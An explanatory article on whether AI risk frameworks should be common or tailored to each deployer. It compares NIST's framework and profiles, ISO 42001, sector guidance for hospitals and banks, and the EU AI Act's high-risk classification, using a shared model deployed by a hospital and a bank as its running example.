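# Should AI risk frameworks be universal or tailored to each deployer?

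## What is an AI risk framework, and what could be made common to everyone?

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, judge and reduce the risks of an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and researchers publish frameworks for general use. Many organisations that use AI write their own, or adapt a general one to their industry.

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. Suppose a hospital and a bank each build an assistant on the same model. The hospital's assistant summarises patient records and answers nurses' questions about drugs. The bank's assistant talks to customers about loans and investments. Both assistants inherit any faults in the model. Should the hospital and the bank work from the same list of risks?

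In the United States, hospitals and banks each already have AI guidance for their own sector. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued theirs in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review lists its seven elements in *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. They include patient privacy, quality monitoring, staff training and the assessment of risk and bias. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced a risk framework for financial services in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* (2026). Both documents draw on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The Treasury adapted it, and the Joint Commission reviewed it, along with several other frameworks, before writing its guidance.

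### The basic terms

Product safety has the clearest vocabulary for this subject. Much of it comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies published for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

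A model's tendency to occasionally give a wrong drug dose confidently is a hazard, even if nobody ever asks it about drugs. The harm is a poisoned patient. In a hospital, the size of the risk depends on how often nurses ask about doses, how often the answer is wrong, and whether a pharmacist checks the order. A bank's assistant with the same hazard carries almost none of the risk, because its users hardly ever ask about drugs.

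Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, which Khlaaf (2023) tries to correct in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is that a language model produces text whose bias harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf turns this into a risk by adding a severity grade ("critical") and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a list of hazards alone leaves out how severe and how likely each one is.

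A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of risk categories with definitions. A framework may contain one but doesn't have to. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from ISO (2018), offers a common approach to any type of risk in any sector, so it is too general to list the risks of a hospital chatbot. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) offers a taxonomy for one industry, with categories such as "Confidential Disclosure" and "Financial Services Misconduct". A hospital and a bank could therefore share a framework and still keep separate lists of risks.

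A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work. EU law calls the developer a "provider". One organisation can be both developer and deployer. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. By that definition, a hospital that builds its own assistant on another company's model is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while the other company remains the provider of the model.

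### Two definitions of risk

*Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris's paper for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, compares four frameworks: the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, the NIST framework, and the AI safety governance framework from China's standards administration. It finds two ways of defining risk, which Leone de Castris calls the organisational and product-safety approaches.

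In the organisational approach, risk is what ISO calls the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. The effect can be good, bad or both, so risk includes opportunities as well as threats. In the product-safety approach, which Guide 51 and the EU AI Act follow, risk concerns harm to people and the world around them, regardless of what happens to the company.

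Leone de Castris classifies the NIST framework as organisational, although its formula for risk is similar to the safety one: it combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The difference is that NIST's formula can cover any kind of consequence, including a missed sales target.

The choice of definition changes what goes on the list. Leone de Castris gives the example of a system that is technically sound and profitable but causes psychological harm, such as addiction, in some users. Suppose the bank's assistant makes trading so pleasant that some customers cannot stop. The table lists this event with three others the bank might consider.

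| What could happen | On the list under the organisational definition? | On the list under the product-safety definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers trade compulsively, and the bank earns more | Only if the bank expects fines, lawsuits or bad press | Yes |
| Staff ignore the assistant, and the bank wastes its investment | Yes | No |
| The assistant attracts more new customers than planned | Yes, as an opportunity | No |
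| The assistant shows one customer's account details to another | Yes, as a legal and reputational cost | Depends on what counts as harm |

In the first row, the definition affects how large the risk is rated as well as whether it is listed. A bank that lists compulsive trading as a legal risk will measure it by the likely cost of litigation, which may be small even when the damage to customers is large.

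The last row shows that agreeing on a definition of "risk" is not enough, because that definition relies on the word "harm", which can also be defined differently. Guide 51's definition of harm covers only health, property and the environment, and the AI Act's article of definitions doesn't define it, although Leone de Castris attributes to both an idea of harm that includes interference with fundamental rights. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC define it in *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the Act. The draft copies Guide 51's definition of risk but changes its definition of harm, adding interference with fundamental rights and removing damage to property or the environment unless it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. A leak of account details is therefore a harm under the draft even if nobody loses money, because it interferes with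 privacy. Under Guide 51, the leak is hard to count as a harm unless some damage to health or property follows.

The split is older than the debate about AI. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) set out a general risk vocabulary and referred readers to Guide 51 for anything to do with safety. People disagree about how much the split matters. Leone de Castris regards the two approaches as closely related and tries to merge them into a single taxonomy. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and dealing with risks to individuals, and it wants standards under the Act to concentrate on individuals. The European draft follows that advice by excluding from its scope the management of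 risks that organisations themselves face.

A bank can put both kinds of entry in one list. But the list doesn't help anyone decide which entry to fund when the bank's interests conflict with the customer's, which is where the two definitions differ.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), a widely used standard usually called ISO 42001, shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty", leaving out the objectives. A note makes each organisation responsible for adopting a view of risk that suits its context, and mentions Guide 51's definition as one option. The hospital could choose the safety definition and the bank the organisational one, and both could conform to the standard with quite different lists of risks.

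### Vocabulary, procedure and thresholds

That possibility suggests that "should frameworks be universal?" is several questions. At least three things can be common or local: the vocabulary (the names and definitions of risks), the procedure (the steps an organisation takes to find and reduce them), and the thresholds (how much risk is acceptable).

The hospital and the bank might agree on a name for confident false answers, and each agree to test for them before launch and keep testing afterwards. But it would be odd for them to accept the same error rate, because one wrong answer in a thousand may be tolerable when customers ask about branch opening hours but would be alarming for morphine doses.

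The European draft divides the matter in roughly this way. It fixes terminology and a process for every provider and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set acceptable levels. Germany's standards body, DIN, scheduled the public enquiry on the draft for 11 September to 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The JRC similarly reasons that standards may be unable to prescribe an accuracy metric and threshold for every high-risk system, so they should specify how providers must choose and justify them.

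The US Treasury divided the common and tailored parts differently. It published a shared AI lexicon together with its risk framework, and an official described the pair as "a common language for AI and a tailored framework" for financial services. But the language is common only within that sector. As Cybersecurity Dive reported, the lexicon concentrates on terms that have a specific meaning in finance, so it would not help the bank and the hospital share what they learn.

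Hospital guidance gives every hospital the same procedure, but the results differ from one hospital to another. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, draws steps from the Joint Commission document, including asking the vendor for data on bias and testing the system on local data.

Another option is to make the thresholds common and leave the procedure open. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A regulator could impose that limit on every manufacturer and let each one decide how to meet it.

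The layers are not fully independent. A common threshold needs a common vocabulary, at least for the thing it limits, because two organisations that count "errors" differently cannot meaningfully apply the same maximum error rate. But organisations can share a vocabulary without sharing thresholds or assessing every risk it names. The hospital can accept the bank's definition of market manipulation without ever assessing that risk. Whether an organisation may skip a category, and whether it must give a reason, is a matter of procedure.

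Another question is who assesses the hazards, which ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a critical issue for anyone drafting a standard. The drafting committee can assess known hazards and write the answers into the standard, or it can leave manufacturers to assess the hazards they identify. The first option suits products whose uses the committee can foresee, so it is a poor fit for general-purpose models. Manufacturers do not have full control over the threshold, though, because Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A hospital's threshold may therefore depend on its own context, but it also depends on the values of people beyond its board.

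### The case for common frameworks and the case for tailored ones

The argument for common frameworks starts with the model that the hospital and the bank share. A fault in it can affect both of them and everyone else who built on it. If the hospital records the result as a medication error and the bank records it as a misleading statement to a customer, a person reading both records has little reason to suspect one cause. Leone de Castris adds that many AI applications share baseline risks, and that a common account of these helps an organisation find at least some of its own. This matters most to a small clinic with no AI specialist, which is unlikely to produce a good list of risks from scratch. The U.S. Department of the Treasury blames inconsistent terminology and uneven practice for difficulties in governance and oversight, though its announcement does not quantify them.

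Tailored lists can also miss risks. The financial services taxonomy covers only risks visible in the content a system produces. Its authors acknowledge that it therefore leaves out the instability that could follow if many firms relied on one model that favoured certain investments.

The argument for tailoring starts with the fact that a hazard's likelihood depends on who uses the system and where, even if the hazard itself can go on a universal list. Guide 51 notes that, with ordinary products, an employer can train workers and insist on protective procedures, but nobody can do that in a private home. Similarly, the hospital's nurses are trained staff at work, while the bank's customers are members of the public, perhaps using a phone late at night.

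Khlaaf goes further, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose model are "intractable" to evaluate until someone defines the conditions of use, because the model has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes an approach from self-driving cars, in which evaluators describe the conditions under which a system should work properly and then use that description to look for hazards. On this view, long catalogues of AI harms are of limited use because they do not show how a harm would arise in a particular setting or how likely it is.

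*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* makes the narrower claim that general-purpose taxonomies are insufficient for real systems, and supports it by deriving categories from the duties of financial firms. This is good evidence that general lists have gaps, but weaker evidence against having one, because a bank could add the missing categories. Khlaaf's objection is harder to meet this way, because even a complete list of categories doesn't provide probabilities. Khlaaf still wants AI, safety and security specialists to use the same terminology, but insists that the assessment itself be local.

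## What do the NIST framework and ISO 42001 fix, and what do they leave open?

The NIST framework and ISO 42001 are general frameworks that already leave much of the assessment to each organisation, as Khlaaf recommends. The Treasury adapted the NIST framework for finance, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO 42001. The hospital and the bank could each use either or both.

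### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. Its core has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes something that should be true of a well-run organisation, for example that it has decided and documented how much risk it will tolerate.

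The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. The hospital decides who answers for AI risk, trains those people, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for failures in systems it buys. The other functions can apply to one system at a time. Under Map, the hospital records the assistant's purpose, its users and the limits of its knowledge. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on people. NIST expects this work to inform an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

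Under Measure, the hospital chooses tests for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and runs them in conditions like those on its wards. NIST also asks the hospital to document any risk it cannot or will not measure. Under Manage, the hospital decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and makes someone responsible for switching the assistant off if it stops working as intended.

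The bank can follow the same steps but test quite different things, or it can follow fewer steps. NIST lets users choose among the categories and perform the functions in any order once they have some governance in place, and it warns that the actions are not a checklist. Two organisations that use the NIST framework may therefore share only some of their procedures.

The framework's shared vocabulary mostly describes good systems, not harmful events. According to NIST, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

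- valid and reliable: it does its intended job correctly and consistently
- safe: it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and hold someone responsible for it
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it reached an output and what the output means
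- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: the organisation has looked for harmful bias and dealt with it

The hospital could use these as headings for a list of risks, with wrong drug doses under "valid and reliable" and leaked records under "privacy-enhanced". But it would still have to work out which events to look for and how to resolve conflicts between the characteristics. For example, NIST notes that some techniques for protecting privacy make a system less accurate when data is sparse, and says the choice between privacy and accuracy depends on the values at stake in each setting.

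### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST leaves this open because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application. It says organisations should follow the laws and guidelines of their sector where they exist and define a reasonable tolerance where they don't. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use where nobody can settle what level of risk is tolerable.

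NIST comes close to a common threshold when it writes that organisations should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks well enough. Its examples are severe harms that are already occurring, significant harms that are imminent, and catastrophic risks. The hospital could apply this fairly easily to an assistant that is poisoning patients, but it would find it much harder to apply to a catastrophic risk that has not yet caused harm, because NIST does not specify a probability or a number of casualties at which work should stop.

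The OCC (2026), the US agency that supervises national banks, has begun to fill in some of what NIST leaves open. It published a framework for its examiners to use in evaluating banks' use of AI. The framework covers risk classification, human oversight, testing and outside vendors, among other subjects, and defines several tiers of risk. The OCC labels both the tiers and the method for assigning them "illustrative", so even a regulator of a single industry has not set them definitively.

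Leaving measurement to each organisation causes problems when one firm builds the model and another uses it. NIST points out that the developer's risk metrics may not match the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose them. Developers often don't know how customers will use the system. If a developer reports errors per thousand test questions and a hospital needs errors per thousand drug orders, the hospital can't calculate its figure from the developer's. NIST doesn't offer a common measure to solve this problem.

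### Profiles

NIST's main tool for tailoring is the profile, a version of the framework for a particular sector, technology or use. One of NIST's examples is a profile for hiring. Some profiles cover a technology used in many sectors. An organisation can also write one profile of what it does now and another of what it wants to do, then compare them to find the gaps. NIST prescribes no template for profiles.

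The generative AI profile, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates to 26 July 2024, cuts across sectors in this way. It also contains what the framework's core lacks, a list of named risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, NIST identifies 12 risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. The website AgentCertified lists them as follows:

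- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, the profile's name for confident false answers
- content that is violent, hateful or otherwise dangerous
- data privacy
- environmental impacts, such as heavy energy use
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which concerns how people and AI systems work together
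- information integrity, which includes the spread of false information
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts that come from other suppliers

The profile also suggests more than 200 voluntary actions. AgentCertified says they are sorted by the four functions and labelled by the type of organisation they suit.

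This gives the hospital and the bank the same 12 names, but not the size of any risk. In the weapons category, for example, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that NIST acknowledges much of the relevant information is already public, but is concerned that a language model could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it. That
depends mainly on the underlying model, and the list doesn't show whether a hospital's records assistant adds anything to the danger.

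The list also omits some risks that matter in particular sectors. For example, the financial services taxonomy described earlier includes financial misconduct, which none of the 12 listed risks covers directly. A bank using the profile would have to add that category itself.

NIST began a profile for critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. A two-page concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), sets out the plan. The profile will keep the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI and apply them to systems such as plant monitoring, autonomous robots and software that responds to cyberattacks. It will give particular weight to predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and the ability to fail safely. Operators often have old equipment spread over large areas, which Sheh and Stanley want risk management to take into account.

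Sheh and Stanley plan for the profile to harmonise definitions between AI and the various infrastructure fields, so that sectors can work together. They also want it to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require in terms those companies can act on. That would address the mismatch between developers' and deployers' measures, at least for these sectors. But the US government counts both health care and financial services as critical infrastructure, so the hospital and the bank could end up with the same tailored profile and still need to adapt it.

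NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. On its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* page, NIST invites people from every infrastructure sector to join a group that will comment on the work.

### The revision and the wording

NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to a notice on the web version of its *Executive Summary*. The 2023 text remained in place during this work. Part of the revision follows a political instruction. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, called on the Department of Commerce, through NIST, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

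The instruction about diversity clearly applies to a category under Govern in NIST's 2023 text that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and to a subcategory recommending that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. The tables that set out the four functions don't mention misinformation or climate change, the subjects of the other two instructions, although one subcategory covers assessing the environmental impact of training and running models. The generative AI profile has closer matches in "information integrity" and "environmental impacts", but the White House's sentence mentions only the framework.

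A second instruction, an executive order of 29 September 2026, made "super intelligence" the official term for AI, and NIST announced that it was updating its communications to match. The OCC's framework for bank examiners uses the new term and has its own lexicon, while the Treasury's lexicon for the same industry uses "AI".

These changes show that whoever maintains a common vocabulary can alter it for reasons unrelated to the evidence about risk. The White House's instruction may have only a modest practical effect, because the framework is voluntary and a hospital can still assess misinformation under any name it likes. The effect would be greater for small organisations that take their list of topics from NIST and don't add to it.

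### How ISO 42001 works

ISO 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its work with AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and information security:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its situation, its role with respect to AI, and what the management system covers |
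| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives and plan how to assess and treat risks |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

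To assess risks, the organisation first writes criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks related to its AI objectives, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and ranks the risks. The method must give consistent and comparable results when the organisation repeats it. This makes the hospital's assessment comparable with last year's, but not with the bank's.

ISO 42001 requires a separate assessment of each AI system's impact on people. The organisation must consider and document how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society, and take the result into account in its risk assessment. This partly reconciles the two definitions of risk described earlier, because a bank that left compulsive trading off its list of risks should still identify it in the impact assessment. The standard doesn't specify how much weight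 the bank must give it.

After assessing its risks, the organisation chooses the controls, or measures, needed to deal with them. It then compares its choice with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary. These are grouped under headings such as data, the life cycle of AI systems, information for users, and relations with suppliers. The organisation can also add controls that Annex A does not list.

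The organisation records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave out an Annex A control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law requires it. This is stricter than the NIST framework, whose users can skip a category without explanation. But the duty to explain applies only to controls, not risks. A bank must give a reason for leaving out a control on data quality, though the Statement does not require it to explain why market manipulation is missing from its list of risks.

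A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives more detailed advice on assessing risk. It applies ISO 31000 to AI, and its annexes suggest objectives and sources of risk to consider. It is guidance, so organisations aren't certified for following it. A hospital that found ISO 42001 too abstract could use ISO/IEC 23894 to decide which risks to look for.

### What a certificate attests

Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, audit organisations against ISO 42001 and issue the certificates, normally on a three-year cycle with yearly checks in between. A certificate means the auditor found that the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. A company can seek certification for one product line and leave the rest of its AI outside that scope.

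An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't show that a model is accurate or safe, that the list of risks is complete, or that the organisation's risk tolerance is sensible.

Suppose the hospital and the bank both earn certificates for their assistants. An auditor could find the same steps in each and quite different contents:

| Step | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for acceptable risk | No dose suggestion reaches a patient without a pharmacist's check | Wrong answers about fees stay below a set rate |
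| Main risks listed | Wrong doses, omissions from summaries, leaked records | Misleading statements about loans, leaked account details, fines |
| Impact assessment | Effects on patients, including those whose first language isn't English | Effects on customers, including those who trade compulsively |
| Annex A controls on training data | Included, because the hospital adjusts the model using its own records | Excluded, because the bank uses the model unchanged |

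Most of these differences are reasonable, because the two assistants do different jobs. A harder case is two banks offering the same trading assistant, built on the same model. The first treats compulsive trading as a harm to customers and limits how often the assistant can prompt them to trade. The second records the same harm in its impact assessment, but measures risk by expected cost to the bank and accepts the risk because that cost is small. Both banks could be certified, and customers could not tell from the identical certificates which one limits the prompts. An auditor could object if the second bank had ignored the harm or broken its own criteria, but would have much less ground to object that those criteria were laxer than the first bank's.

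### Evidence on adoption and effect

The best evidence that organisations use the NIST framework is that the Treasury built on it and the Joint Commission reviewed it before writing guidance for hospitals. This shows that the framework influences people who write guidance, but not whether it changes practice on hospital wards. Because the framework is voluntary and organisations can choose which parts to apply, counting those that claim to follow it would tell us little about what they do. ISO 42001 certificates are easier to count, but the total would include both firms that certified a single product and firms that certified everything.

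Evidence that either framework reduces harm is even scarcer. NIST published version 1.0 before evaluating its effectiveness, and planned to do that later, including finding ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of systems. In the meantime, it encouraged users to check whether the framework had helped them. The nine benefits NIST expected, including better documentation, clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system, and more information sharing, all concern how organisations work rather than how many people are harmed.

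A lower incident rate among certified firms would not show that certification was the cause, because firms that pay for an audit probably already manage risk better than average. A more convincing study would follow similar firms before and after they adopted a framework and count incidents the same way throughout.

### How much of this is only procedure?

Both documents mainly standardise procedure, but their lists and annexes also name some subjects to examine. In the core of the NIST framework, the Measure function has separate entries for validity, safety, security, transparency, explanation, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. A hospital that worked through all of them would at least have to consider each subject, including any it would not have thought of on its own. The generative AI profile goes further by naming 12 risks, and is the clearest exception to the focus on procedure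 in NIST's material.

The controls in Annex A of ISO 42001 mostly require an organisation to define, document or carry out a process. One of them, for instance, requires it to assess a system's effects on individuals and groups, but doesn't name the effects. Annex B suggests some, such as effects on health, finances and human rights, and Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, including the level of automation and the complexity of the setting. Both lists are prompts, and an organisation can conform to the standard with a quite different list of risks.

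NIST's more recent work supports both tailoring and standardisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft that again offers a procedure, a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own AI evaluations instead of relying on uniform tests. But in November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy and terminology of attacks on machine learning systems, with a glossary, for comment until 18 December. NIST says it aims to establish a common language on which other standards can build.

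A shared vocabulary may be easier to develop for security than for most subjects. Hiding instructions in a document works in much the same way against the hospital's assistant as against the bank's, so both organizations have a reason to use the same name for the attack. Each would still have to work out separately what the attacker could gain and how much protection is enough.

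## How does the EU AI Act decide what is high-risk?

NIST and ISO leave each organisation to decide which of its AI systems need the most care. The EU AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, makes much of that decision in advance by listing products and uses that legislators consider high-risk. Anyone who supplies an AI system for one of them must meet a common set of requirements. But whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, so the same model can be used in a high-risk system in a hospital and a lightly regulated one in a kitchen.

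The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the amended text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | Nobody may supply or use a system for this |
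| High-risk | Ranking job applicants | The provider must manage risks, test the system and document it, and deployers have duties too |
| Transparency | Generating synthetic images or audio | The provider must mark the output as artificial |
| Everything else | Suggesting recipes | Few duties |

A system can belong to the high-risk and transparency tiers at once. General-purpose models have separate rules that apply to the model, not to the products built on it.

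### Annex I: products that already have safety rules

An AI system can be high-risk by two routes. The first is based on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws covering products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

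A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. Software that tunes combustion to save gas has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the family cold or with a higher bill. So even with a fixed list of product laws, classifying a system requires judgement about how each appliance works.

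The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed this route in July 2026, explaining that the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The combustion software would probably still count, because its failure would be dangerous.

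The amendments also let whole industries depart from the common rules. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), notes that the amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where fewer of the Act's obligations apply. For products in the other part, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

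### Annex III: listed uses

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the named uses are judging eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, handling emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients.

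The bank's assistant can therefore explain a loan without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it judges whether a customer is creditworthy. A system that assesses a company's credit using only company accounts is outside the list, because the list covers only the credit of natural persons.

Compulsive trading, the harm discussed earlier, may well be a risk under the Act's definition, because it can damage customers' health. But Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, doesn't cover an assistant that makes trading too pleasant, so this harm would not require the bank to follow the high-risk rules.

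The Act defines a system's purpose as the one the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Human involvement makes no difference at this step, so a tool that ranks job applicants is on the list even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant presented as suitable for almost anything would count as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the assistant screening CVs. If the final guidelines follow the draft, companies that sell general assistants will have to rule out the listed high-risk uses in all their materials or meet the high-risk requirements.

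### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a use listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and the system has to meet only one of them. The European Commission gives examples of each:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
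- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, and doesn't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, such as by finding the legal provisions an official needs to decide a benefits claim.

The Commission treats these conditions as the whole test, with no separate estimate of how risky the system is. A company therefore could not exempt an applicant-ranking tool by showing that it is unusually accurate, because exemption depends on the kind of task the tool performs.

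A system that profiles people for a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. The system could meet the third condition, but it cannot be exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

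Providers decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later overrule them and fine any provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

### Three uses of one model

Suppose three companies build products on the same general-purpose model. One product ranks patients arriving at an emergency department, one ranks job applicants, and one suggests recipes.

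| Step | Hospital triage | Screening job applicants | Suggesting recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment? | Yes, if it is a medical device of that kind | No | No |
| Does Annex III list the use? | Yes, under essential services | Yes, under employment | No |
| Does Article 6(3) exempt it? | No | No | Doesn't arise |
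| Result | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The triage tool is high-risk by either route. If it makes clinical assessments, it may be a medical device and fall under Annex I. If it only ranks patients, without clinical assessment or diagnosis, the European Commission places it under Annex III. The exemption doesn't apply, because the ranking affects who sees a doctor first. Other hospital tools, such as those that schedule appointments or estimate healing times to plan bed use, fall outside this Annex III entry.

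The recruitment tool evaluates applicants using their personal data, which is profiling and rules out the exemption. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard format could be exempt. In the Commission's draft, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but software that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not.

The recipe tool appears on neither list. It would not be high-risk even if it sometimes left out an allergen and a user died, because classification depends on whether the use is listed, not on how severe the harm could be. If the same software also controlled an oven, its provider would have to go back to the first step.

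Real systems are often harder to classify. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in companies against a draft of the Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. That last figure is out of date, because the study came before the final exemption, the rule on profiling and the Commission's draft worked examples. But the part of the Commission's draft on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages, which suggests that the boundaries are still not obvious.

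### Annex XIII: models with systemic risk

The Act may separately classify the model behind all three products. It treats a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

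The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this figure. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's number of parameters, training data, computing power used, capability test results, autonomy and number of users. If the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the market.

A developer can measure computing power before anyone has built a product. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The other criteria allow for this, but they make the result less predictable. Providers of these models must assess large-scale risks, guided by a Code of Practice, whatever field their customers work in.

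### Who must assess what?

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates how large those risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. Once the system is in use, the provider adds any risks that monitoring reveals to this assessment.

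All providers follow this procedure, but the Act does not set a common threshold. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and each provider tests its system against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets beforehand to suit the intended purpose. The triage company and the recruitment company will choose quite different ones.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a clearer display would make nurses less likely to trust a wrong ranking, the triage company must address that risk. It doesn't have to address the risk that a hospital has too few nurses on the night shift to check the rankings.

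The hospital is responsible for that part. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so the Act tailors that duty to one sector.

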